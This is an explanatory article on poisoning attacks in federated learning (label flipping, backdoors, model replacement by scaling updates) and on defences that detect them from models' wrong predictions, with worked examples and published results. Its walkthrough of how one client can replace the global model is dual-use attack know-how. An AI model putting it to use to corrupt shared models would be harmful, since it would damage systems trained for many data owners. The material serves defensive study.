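# Detecting attacks on federated learning from a model's wrong predictions

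## Federated learning, poisoning, and the two places to look for it

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result of that training to a central server, which combines the results from all the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list several deployments: next-word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

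Because the data stay private, the server cannot check them. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client corrupts the shared model by training on false data or by sending back updates that no honest training would produce. Most detectors look for poisoning in the updates that clients send. Others run the model on test examples and look for unusual patterns in its mistakes, which is difficult because some attackers deliberately leave the model's ordinary predictions intact.

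### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, changing the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a continuous measure of how far the predictions are from the correct labels. The result is a local model, and the difference between it and the global model the client started from is the client's update.

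The server now averages the updates, and in the method of McMahan and colleagues a client with more data counts for more:

G′ = G + Σ (nₖ / n) (Lₖ − G)

Here G is the old global model and G′ the new one, Lₖ is the local model of client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total for all clients in the round. Suppose that three clients take part and that one parameter of the global model stands at 2.0:

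| Client | Training examples | Weight | Local value | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 2.6 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 2.1 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to 0.06, so the parameter moves to 2.06. The server updates every other parameter the same way, of which there may be millions, and then the next round begins.

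Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks may not give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the models had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model. The second result is the relevant one for federated learning, because all clients in a round start from the same parameters.

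### Uneven data and hidden updates

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that data are IID ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that each client's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool. Client data are usually non-IID. A phone holds what one person photographs and types, and some people use an app far more than others, so datasets differ in size as well as content. Researchers often have to imitate these differences because most of the standard datasets were not made for federated learning, as Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*. A common and rather extreme method gives each client only two of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. FEMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, comes already divided by writer.

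Non-IID data make defence harder, because honest clients' models differ from one another. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, observe that honest local models tend to overfit their small datasets and can be quite inaccurate. The server should still accept them, since the reason for having so many clients is to learn from unusual data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, conclude from their survey that non-IID data make poisoning easier and weaken the usual defences against it. Non-IID data also make models harder to test, because a client with images from only two of ten classes cannot test a model on the other eight.

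The second obstacle is secure aggregation, which the designers of federated learning introduced deliberately because updates can leak the data behind them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which each word has at least one parameter that changes only if the user has typed it. Anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user has recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals only that sum to it.

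Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to submit 3, 5 and 2. A and B agree on 40, A and C on −15, and B and C on 22, and the client earlier in the alphabet does the adding. A sends 3 + 40 − 15 = 28, B sends 5 − 40 + 22 = −13, and C sends 2 + 15 − 22 = −5. Individually, these figures reveal nothing useful, but they add up to 10, as do the originals. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks entirely random. If a client drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so Bonawitz and colleagues have clients give one another shares of their secrets, which the server can use to reconstruct the missing masks. Their protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the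 server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits each secure sum to hundreds of users.

Secure aggregation has a considerable security drawback. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, it prevents the server from detecting that a sum includes a malicious contribution or identifying who made it. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem as a loss of accountability. The server still has the global model, though, and nothing in the protocol prevents anyone from testing it.

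### The attacks and the measures of their success

An attacker can poison the data, by corrupting a client's training examples and then training as instructed, or the update, by changing its numbers directly. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates direct manipulation as the stronger method, since the update need not be one that ordinary training could produce. For a detector that looks at errors, the attacker's aim matters more than the method. The formulas below follow *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023). In them, x is an input, y is its correct label, G(x) is the label the global model predicts, and Pr is the share of test examples for which the statement in brackets holds.

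An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything. Crude versions submit random noise, or reverse the sign of an honest update so that the model moves away from the solution. The attacker wants to minimise the main accuracy:

Main accuracy = Pr[G(x) = y], over all test examples

A label-flipping attack is narrower. The attacker takes all training examples of one class, the source, and relabels them as another, the target. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, point out that this requires no knowledge of the model and hardly any skill. There are two measures for it, and both use only test examples of the source class s, with t as the target class:

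Recall on the source class = Pr[G(x) = s], over examples with y = s

Attack success rate = Pr[G(x) = t], over examples with y = s

If the attacker wants the model to classify dogs as cats, a dog that the model mistakes for a horse lowers the recall but does not count towards the attack success rate.

Such an attack may barely lower main accuracy. Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, which they spread evenly over 50 clients. When 40% of the clients were malicious, recall on dogs fell to 0%, but main accuracy only fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the images, so misclassifying every dog can lower main accuracy by at most ten points. Forty percent is a very large share of attackers. With 10%, recall on dogs fell by about 8 points.

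A backdoor attack produces a chosen wrong answer only on inputs that have some feature the attacker has picked. The feature may be a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels that the attacker stamps on an image. It may also be something that occurs naturally, in which case nobody has to tamper with the input: Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added and t is again the target class, the measure is:

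Backdoor accuracy = Pr[G(T(x)) = t], over examples with y ≠ t

A natural feature doesn't have to be added to the inputs, so one takes a set of inputs that already have it and counts how many get the target label.

A defender can compute only some of these measures. Main accuracy and the recall on each class require only labelled test data. A defender can also find the attack success rate by checking every pair of source and target classes, since ten classes make only 90 pairs. But a defender cannot compute backdoor accuracy, as Andreina and colleagues stress, because only the attacker knows which inputs trigger the backdoor. Some attackers choose inputs so rare that ordinary test data rarely include them.

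### How one client can replace the global model

Averaging limits a lone attacker's influence, but the attacker can overcome this by scaling up its update. Suppose client A from the example above, which has a weight of 0.1, wants to move the parameter from 2.0 to 5.0. The contributions of B and C happen to cancel, so if A submits an update of +3, the server multiplies it by 0.1 and the parameter reaches only 2.3. If A multiplies its update by ten before sending it, the resulting +30 contributes +3.0 after weighting, and the parameter reaches 5.0. If A does this with every parameter, the new global model is the one A trained in private.

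Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The scaling factor is one divided by the attacker's weight in the average. The method works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel out. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar attack, which they call boosting, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which had 100 clients with ten participating in each round, one malicious client raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded slowly as honest clients continued training. An attacker who poisoned the data without scaling its update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who used scaling needed to control only 1% of the clients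 to match the result of one who controlled 20% without scaling.

It is less clear how likely model replacement is in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers it less realistic than a slow attack, in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds, because replacement requires a more powerful attacker. An update at ten times its natural size is also easy for the server to notice, unless secure aggregation hides individual updates from it.

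### Updates and errors as evidence

Bhagoji and colleagues name two checks a server could make on an update, neither of which is part of standard federated learning. The server could compare the update statistically with the others, or add it to the global model and test the result on validation data (examples held back from training).

Update-based detectors compare updates statistically by treating each one as a vector. An update with a million parameters becomes a vector in a million-dimensional space, and the detectors flag vectors whose length, direction or distance from the others is unusual. These detectors can work without test data, but they generally need access to individual updates, and they can only detect malicious updates that differ from honest ones.

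That last condition may fail. *PoCQ* (2026) tested its defence for federated learning without a central server against an attack that keeps malicious updates within the range of honest ones. On non-IID data, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.692 to the reference direction, while the honest updates averaged only 0.226. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The defence rejected none of the malicious updates. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) claims more broadly that rules which inspect updates offer no barrier to poisoned data, because an update does not show whether the data behind it were honest. That claim is too general, because Tolpegin and colleagues could clearly separate label-flipping clients from honest ones by their updates, although they used IID data.

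The defender can instead examine a model's behaviour on test inputs. A misclassification-based detector counts wrong labels and looks for unusual patterns among them, such as a sudden rise in errors on one class. The wider group of prediction-based detectors also uses the loss, the model's confidence or other outputs. These detectors need test data that resemble the clients' data, and they need correct labels to count errors. Kabir and colleagues doubt that a server can usually collect such data where privacy matters. The clients do have the data and can serve as validators who test a model and report the result, but a malicious validator can lie.

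A defence can use clean data at the server without being prediction-based. The well-known defence FLTrust trains a reference model on such data, then measures whether each client's update points in a similar direction. It never counts a client's mistakes, so its evidence is geometric, although *GuardFed* (2025) and *FedFG* (2026) both class it with the methods that evaluate or validate client models.

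The defender can test either the local models or the global model. Testing each local model requires access to individual contributions, as the geometric methods do, and so conflicts with secure aggregation. Testing the global model avoids this conflict, but the result applies to the whole round and does not identify the attacker. Kabir and colleagues also object that an attacker who poisons every round could cause every global model to be rejected and so halt training.

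Andreina and colleagues checked the global model for attacks by examining its errors on each class. None of the validators in their experiments held any backdoor inputs, so they could not observe the backdoor directly. They relied on a side effect of planting a backdoor, which tends to change the model's errors on one or a few classes of ordinary data. Whether errors alone can reveal an attack depends on how regularly poisoning changes them in this way, and on whether a defender can distinguish that change from the ones that honest training on uneven data produces in every round.

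## What poisoning does to the pattern of wrong predictions

A model's accuracy gives no clue to which classes it gets wrong or what it mistakes them for. For that, a defender needs a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each correct class and one column for each predicted class. Each test example adds one to the cell where its correct class meets the model's prediction. Suppose the server tests a clean model on 300 images, 100 each of cars, birds and dogs:

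| Correct class | Labelled car | Labelled bird | Labelled dog | Errors in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Bird | 3 | 88 | 9 | 12 |
| Dog | 5 | 7 | 88 | 12 |
| Errors in column | 8 | 11 | 15 | 34 |

The diagonal from car–car to dog–dog holds the correct predictions, 266 in all, so accuracy is 88.7%. The other six cells hold the 34 errors. Andreina and colleagues add these up by row and by column, which gives two measures for each class y:

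Source-focused error of y = (members of y that get another label) / (all test examples)

Target-focused error of y = (members of other classes that get the label y) / (all test examples)

For birds, the source-focused error is 12/300, or 4.0%, and the target-focused error is 11/300, or 3.7%. Every wrong prediction counts once in a row and once in a column, so both measures add up to the same total across the classes, here 11.3%.

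*Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, Möllering's master's thesis that preceded the BaFFLe paper, instead divides the row errors by the size of the class and the column errors by the number of examples outside it. The two figures for birds then become 12% and 5.5%. Dividing by the whole test set gives each class weight in proportion to its size. If a class makes up 1% of a client's test data, its source-focused error cannot exceed 1%, even when the model gets every member wrong.

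### The trace of each attack

Now suppose that three attackers each poison a copy of this model. The untargeted attack damages predictions for all three classes. The label-flipping attack causes the model to label 40 more dogs as birds and changes nothing else. The backdoor attack causes it to label cars with racing stripes as birds. No test image contains such a car, but as a side effect the model now also mistakes six more ordinary cars and two more dogs for birds. As percentages of the test set, the errors are:

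| Error | Clean | Untargeted | Label-flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-focused, car | 3.3 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Source-focused, bird | 4.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Source-focused, dog | 4.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| Target-focused, car | 2.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Target-focused, bird | 3.7 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| Target-focused, dog | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All errors | 11.3 | 39.0 | 24.7 | 14.0 |

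The untargeted attack raises every error rate, and the server could detect it from accuracy alone. Label flipping raises the source-focused error of dogs and the target-focused error of birds by 13.3 points each, because both increases come from a single cell of the confusion matrix. The backdoor adds eight errors, compared with 40 for label flipping, and lowers accuracy by less than three points. If the test set had ten classes of 100 images each, those eight errors would lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

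An attacker may also flip several classes to the same label, which concentrates the errors in one column. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Of their 40 clients, seven relabelled trousers, pullovers and dresses as sneakers, and ten more added noise to their updates or reversed the updates' sign. When the server averaged the updates, the final model labelled nearly all the trousers (940 pairs) as sneakers. The target-focused error of sneakers combines the errors from all three flipped classes, whereas each source-focused error includes those from only one class.

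### Label flipping in practice

Real label-flipping attacks are less tidy than the example. Kabir and colleagues ran one on four datasets, with 40% of the clients malicious, and compared plain averaging with an ideal server that removes every malicious update. Each cell below gives the percentage for the ideal server, then for plain averaging. The column for other wrong labels is 100 minus the sum of the paper's recall and attack success rate.

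| Dataset | Source class labelled correctly | Labelled as the target | Given another wrong label | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6 → 50.7 | 4.5 → 42.1 | 11.9 → 7.3 | 78.8 → 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.0 → 36.9 | 6.4 → 36.0 | 11.6 → 27.1 | 87.8 → 82.9 |
| E-MNIST (handwriting) | 99.3 → 64.4 | 0.2 → 34.5 | 0.5 → 1.2 | 99.4 → 96.0 |
| LOAN (tabular data) | 95.9 → 47.6 | 4.0 → 52.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 95.4 → 76.9 |

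On three of the datasets, nearly all the new errors were in the target class. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned model also assigned the target label to some images that the clean model had given other wrong labels. On Fashion-MNIST, however, about a third of the source images that the model no longer recognised went to classes the attacker had not chosen. A detector that checked only for a single enlarged cell in the confusion matrix would miss these errors, but the source-focused error includes them.

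The size of the trace depends heavily on the number of attackers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, recall on dogs did not change when one of the 50 clients was malicious, but it fell by 49.5 points when 15 were. A single label-flipping client therefore does no visible harm and leaves no visible trace. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that goes further and finds this kind of poisoning largely ineffective in federated learning, because averaging dilutes it.

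A large cell in the confusion matrix can appear without an attack. Before any poisoning, Tolpegin and colleagues' model already labelled 200 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds. Similarity between the classes did not clearly make an attack stronger. With 30% of clients malicious, recall fell by 49.5 points for dogs and 48.3 points for airplanes. A defender should therefore compare each class with its own past results instead of with other classes.

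### Why a backdoor disturbs clean inputs

A backdoor can change a model's predictions on ordinary inputs, although in principle it need not. Training a network to classify striped cars as birds changes some of the parameters it also uses to recognise plain cars. The network may then classify a plain car as a bird if the car is near the boundary between the two classes.

Attackers try to prevent this by mixing correctly labelled examples into their training data. But a model trains on small batches of examples, adjusting its parameters once per batch, and every poisoned example in a batch takes the place of a clean one. Kabir and colleagues say this is why a more heavily poisoned model improves less on its ordinary task.

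Scaling up the update to overpower the other clients makes the damage worse. Möllering planted a green-car backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Multiplying the attacker's update by 20 reduced main-task accuracy by about 30%. Multiplying it by ten barely affected accuracy but planted a weaker backdoor. In both cases, the backdoor faded quickly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported a more favourable result for the attacker with model replacement.

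Andreina and colleagues looked for the side effect by comparing clean CIFAR-10 models with models they had backdoored by model replacement. They report that it appeared in the backdoored models, whereas honest updates left each class's error rate roughly steady from one round to the next. Their example plot covers only class 7, which is horses in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering. Their main CIFAR-10 attack made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. If the plot comes from that attack, the disturbance can reach a class the attacker was not targeting, but one class is little evidence of how regularly this happens.

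Möllering measured this in her thesis over twelve runs of about 3,000 rounds each, in which a malicious client submitted a backdoored update every tenth round. After each round, she computed a confusion matrix from 10,000 test images and added up the differences between the classes' error rates. The sum peaked at every tenth round, when the client attacked. A round stood out if the sum of the differences in target-focused error lay more than three standard deviations from its recent average. In one run, 98.5% of the poisoned rounds stood out, but across all twelve runs only 65% did, with large differences between runs. About 5% of the clean rounds stood out as well. Poisoning therefore does change the pattern of wrong predictions, but often too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

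### Can an attacker poison too lightly to leave a trace?

If the side effect comes from poisoned examples crowding out clean ones, an attacker could reduce it by using fewer poisoned examples. Kabir and colleagues tested this with a distributed backdoor attack, in which several clients each plant one piece of the trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples per batch and scored each resulting model by how much its loss improved on the previous global model's, using the class with the least improvement. Their defence, FLShield, keeps only the better-scoring half of the models.

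The more poisoned examples the attacker used, the worse its models scored, and they reached the better-scoring half only when it used extremely few. With fewer than eight per batch, however, the backdoor did not work even when the server had no defence. With four, backdoor accuracy was 3.31%, little more than ordinary mistakes produce. In the same researchers' main tests of this attack, models built without any malicious updates had a backdoor accuracy of 2.75% on CIFAR-10 and 3.03% on Fashion-MNIST. For this attack, at least, using few enough poisoned examples to pass the filter made the backdoor ineffective.

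But when Kabir and colleagues used the accuracy on each class instead of the loss, they could no longer distinguish the backdoored models from the honest ones. Loss is more sensitive because it can change even when the predicted label stays the same. For example, if the probability that a model assigns to the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the label is still correct and the number of wrong labels stays the same, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

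Andreina and colleagues did see backdoors in the error counts, but they tested a different kind of attack. Their attacker scaled up one update until it replaced the global model, while the distributed attack spreads the backdoor across many modest updates. It seems plausible that a large change to the model pushes some ordinary images into another class, while a small one only moves them closer to the boundary. Some attackers also train specifically to avoid causing errors on ordinary images, as a later section describes.

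### How much errors move by chance

Honest training changes predictions too. Between one round and the next, the model starts to get some images wrong and others right. Suppose that a share p of a class's n test images changes in one of these two ways, that both are equally likely, and that each image changes independently of the others. On average the gains and losses cancel, but in any particular round they rarely do so exactly. Each image adds p to the variance of the net number of new errors, so the standard deviation of that number is √(np). Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the change in the class's error rate, measured as a share of the class's own images:

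√(np) / n = √(p / n)

If 4% of the predictions change, the result is:

| Test images in the class | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points |

In the three-class example, the backdoor raised the model's error rate on cars from 10% to 16%. With 1,000 test images of cars, that six-point rise is more than nine standard deviations, so chance would almost never produce it. With 50 images, it is three extra errors. A single class will show a rise at least that large in about 4% of clean rounds, and a detector that watches ten such classes will see at least one such rise in nearly a third of clean rounds.

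Both situations occur in practice. Möllering gave the server the full CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class. When she instead divided the test images evenly among 100 clients, each got 100, or about ten per class. With so few images, a six-point change is within one standard deviation, so a single client can hardly detect a subtle backdoor. Dividing the error counts by the size of the whole test set, as Andreina and colleagues do, does not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

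The formula is also too optimistic, because predictions for different images do not change independently. One update may improve or worsen the model's recognition of all dark-coloured dogs, changing many predictions in the same direction. More test images would not remove this variation, since it reflects a real change in the model.

### Innocent changes that look like attacks

Much of that real change comes from uneven client data. If a round happens to draw several clients with many pictures of birds, the new global model may label more things as birds, and the target-focused error of birds then rises just as it would after an attack. Möllering found that main accuracy fluctuated much more when she distributed the data unevenly, even without malicious clients. These fluctuations also helped hide attacks, and backdoors lasted longer when the data was uneven.

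A defender has few test images of rare classes, so the error rates for those classes fluctuate. An abrupt change in the model's predictions for a rare class may also be an improvement, caused by a client with many examples of that class joining the round. Gupta and colleagues describe honest clients whose data are partly poor, such as the owner of a cheap camera that takes blurred pictures. These clients' updates can resemble malicious ones, but the same camera may have captured things nobody else has photographed.

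Honest updates can also change a model's error rates sharply in the first few hundred rounds, because the model is improving so quickly. Andreina and colleagues warn that a detector may reject these updates and slow down training. When they trained a model from scratch, they switched their detector on only after about 500 rounds. They had the attacker insert backdoors at rounds 100 and 300, before the detector was on, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of both backdoors dropped sharply within a round.

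## Testing each client's model at the server

Without secure aggregation, a server receives every client's model separately, so it can run each one on test data and leave out those that perform badly.

The idea is older than federated learning. Reject on Negative Impact is a rule for removing poisoned examples from an ordinary training set. The defender trains the model with and without a given example, and discards the example if including it raises the error rate noticeably. In federated learning, the server has no training examples to discard, and an attacker who manipulates the update directly may not have any poisoned ones.

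### Leaving out one client at a time

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, applied the rule to local models instead of examples. In every round, the server takes these steps:

1. It combines all the local models into a global model A and measures A's error rate on validation data.
2. For each client i, it combines all the models except that client's into a global model Bᵢ and measures its error rate too.
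3. It computes the client's impact, which is the error rate of A minus the error rate of Bᵢ.
4. It drops the c clients with the largest impact and combines the rest. Here c is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects.

Error-rate-based rejection measures a client's impact by comparing the global model's error rate with and without that client. Suppose the model that combines all clients mislabels 14 of 100 validation examples. If the combination without client 7 mislabels only 12, client 7 has an impact of +2 percentage points. If the combination without client 8 mislabels 15, client 8 has an impact of −1 point, which is a reason to keep it. With 100 clients, the server has to build and test 101 global models per round, one that includes every client and 100 that each leave one out.

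Loss-based rejection follows the same steps but uses the difference in loss. Both rules require the server to know c. Zeno, another defence that scores each update on a small dataset at the server, also requires this, according to *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022).

Fang and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST with logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server had 100 validation examples. After rejecting clients, the server combined the remaining models by one of three update-based rules. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. Krum selects the local model closest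 to its nearest neighbours.

The attacks were untargeted, and each exploited a particular rule. The malicious clients estimated which way the global model would move and submitted models that pushed it in the opposite direction. The table gives the error rate of the final model:

| Combining rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based rejection | Loss-based rejection | Both together |
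|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Against the trimmed-mean attack, loss-based rejection brought the error rate back to that of an unattacked model, while error-based rejection barely helped the trimmed mean and made the median perform worse. Both methods failed against the Krum attack. The combined rule, which drops every client that either test would drop, still left Krum with an error rate of 0.48.

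A likely reason is that leaving out any one malicious client barely changes the error rate, although the 20 together ruin the model. Krum uses one client's model as the global model, so leaving out any other client usually changes nothing. If the chosen model is malicious, leaving it out makes Krum choose again. Because the attack places the malicious models close together so that Krum will favour them, the next choice is probably a near-copy with much the same error rate.

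In the last two rows, rejection made the results worse. Fang and colleagues explain that the server may be discarding honest models. If all 20 discarded models are honest, the malicious share of the remainder rises from 20% to 25%. When there was no attack, discarding 20 honest models in every round did not raise the error rate, though that may not hold for harder tasks. Fang and colleagues also warn that both rules slow the model's adaptation to new data, because a client that brings such data can look malicious.

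### Why counted errors are too coarse

With 100 validation examples, an error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point. Leaving one client's model out of the average rarely causes even one such step. If the average weights 100 models equally, leaving one out moves each parameter by about 1% of the distance between that client's value and the average. Few images are close enough to the boundary between two classes for this to change their predicted label.

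Many clients will therefore have an impact of exactly zero, but the server still has to drop 20 clients. If only eight have a positive impact, it has to choose the other twelve from those tied at zero, with no evidence to separate them. An honest client whose model happens to tip one borderline image into the wrong class gets an impact of one point, which may put it near the top of the list.

Loss doesn't have this problem, as Kabir and colleagues' tests of FLShield suggested. If including a malicious client lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct digit from 0.80 to 0.79 on every validation example, the client's error impact is zero, but the average loss rises from 0.223 to 0.236. The server can compare that 0.013 increase with the changes in loss from including other clients. A larger validation set would also help, since 10,000 examples would let the server measure error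 in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point, but a server in federated learning seldom has that many.

Loss is also more sensitive to differences between honest clients' data. A client whose handwriting samples differ from the server's may raise the validation loss slightly in every round, and a rule that always drops the c worst clients would exclude it permanently.

### Comparing each client with the average

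The server can also test each local model separately, which makes differences between clients larger because averaging hasn't diluted them. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022) proposes average accuracy deviation detection, in which the server measures every local model's accuracy and flags any model whose accuracy is too far below the clients' average.

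Valadi and colleagues use a threshold that depends only on the round. The formula in their code allows a model's accuracy to be about 13 percentage points below the clients' average in the first round but only 5 points below it in the sixteenth, because honest clients' accuracies draw closer together as training continues. A second version of the detector also compares the model's accuracy on each class with the clients' average for that class. They made the permitted gap for each class four to five times as wide to keep false alarms rare.

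They divided the CIFAR-10 training images equally among ten clients, two of them malicious, and trained for 16 rounds. The server therefore tested 160 local models, of which 32 were malicious, on up to 10,000 test images:

| What the malicious clients did | Accuracy compared | Malicious models flagged (of 32) | Honest models flagged (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave random labels to 900 of 2,500 images | Overall | 16 | 3 |
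| Relabelled one class as another | Overall | 14 | 1 |
| Gave random labels to one class | Overall | 6 | 3 |
| Gave random labels to one class | Overall and by class | 22 | 3 |
| Distorted the pixels of every image | Overall | 16 | 3 |
| Returned the global model unchanged | Overall and by class | 6 | 3 |

Checking overall accuracy revealed at most half of the malicious models in these runs. When the attack affected only one class, checking accuracy on each class separately raised the number detected from 6 to 22 without more false alarms. But the attacks were weak, and most lowered the global model's accuracy by only one or two points. Valadi and colleagues deliberately kept them weak because stronger attacks would have been easier to detect.

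The last attack is free-riding, in which a client sends back the model it received unchanged. The detector flagged it only in the first three rounds, when honest training still improved the model quickly. Valadi and colleagues also tried disconnecting clients after three detections. This removed both free-riders but could not recover the data they withheld, and the final accuracy was 1.14 points below normal, compared with 1.01 points when they stayed.

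The serious weakness is that all ten clients had the same mix of classes. Suppose nine honest clients each reach 80% accuracy, while a tenth, also honest, has images from only a few classes and reaches 40%. The average is 76%, so the tenth client is 36 points below it and the server flags it in any round. Widening the threshold to accept this client would also admit a malicious model that was wrong on a third of the images. Valadi and colleagues name uneven data as a weak point but did not test it. They also advise limiting the class comparison to classes that every client has, but an attacker could then poison the other classes.

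Raza and colleagues object more generally to using accuracy as evidence. A model trained on clean data may be inaccurate because the client had few examples, trained too briefly or chose poor settings. A malicious client that gets hold of the test examples can score highly by training on them.

The server can instead examine how a client's model processes an image. It first trains a reference model on a public dataset and records the activity in its last hidden layer, the stage just before the final prediction. It then trains an auditor, a classifier that learns what these records look like and marks anything different as abnormal. To test a client, the server runs the client's model on public test data and measures the share of records that the auditor marks as abnormal. The auditor marks some of the reference model's own records as abnormal too, so the server allows for this when it sets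 the limit. If the share for the reference model is 5% on its training data and 8% on its test data, the server adds the 3-point difference to the 8% and accepts clients with a share of up to 11%.

Raza and colleagues report good results in classifying heart recordings and human movements. But the server needs a public dataset that covers every class and that no attacker can alter. They acknowledge that this may look like a strong assumption but point out that some fields, such as health research, have public datasets.

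### Making test data from the global model

A server without any data could try to make its own. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeFL, in which the server makes data from the sequence of global models in the first 25 or 30 rounds. Each change from one model to the next reflects what the model learned from the clients' data, so the server looks for artificial examples that would have produced the same changes.

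It begins with 100 arbitrary examples and labels. It picks an early global model, say that of round 4, trains it for 15 steps on the artificial examples, and compares the result with the real global model of round 19. The comparison uses the squared distance between the two sets of parameters:

Distance = ‖ŵ − w₁₉‖²

Here ŵ is the model after training on the artificial examples, and w₁₉ is the real model. The server adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce this distance, then picks another starting round and repeats the process, 5,000 to 10,000 times depending on the dataset. The examples don't need to resemble the clients' data. According to Dou and colleagues, it is enough that honest and malicious models behave differently on them.

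From then on, the server computes the loss of each local model on these 100 examples. SafeFL has two ways of choosing which clients to keep. The first keeps those whose loss is no higher than the median and gives more weight to lower losses, so that a model with half the loss counts twice as much. The second clusters the clients by loss and keeps the largest cluster.

Dou and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. Detection accuracy is the share of clients that the server classified correctly:

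| Attack | Median version | Clustering version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted, designed for the trimmed mean | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor with a scaled update | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The figures for the median version cannot be right if the server applied the rule as described. Half of the clients are always above the median, so with no malicious clients the server would wrongly flag about half of them, and its accuracy would be about 0.50, not the reported 0.94. With 30 malicious clients, the server would flag 20 honest ones even if it caught every attacker, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.80. The false positive and false negative rates in the same results table agree with the accuracies only if one swaps the two columns.

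The clustering version does not have the first problem, and its results are strong, even on uneven data. Its detection accuracy stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 across five degrees of unevenness and the three non-adaptive attacks in the table. Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL generally outperformed the update-based detectors they tried.

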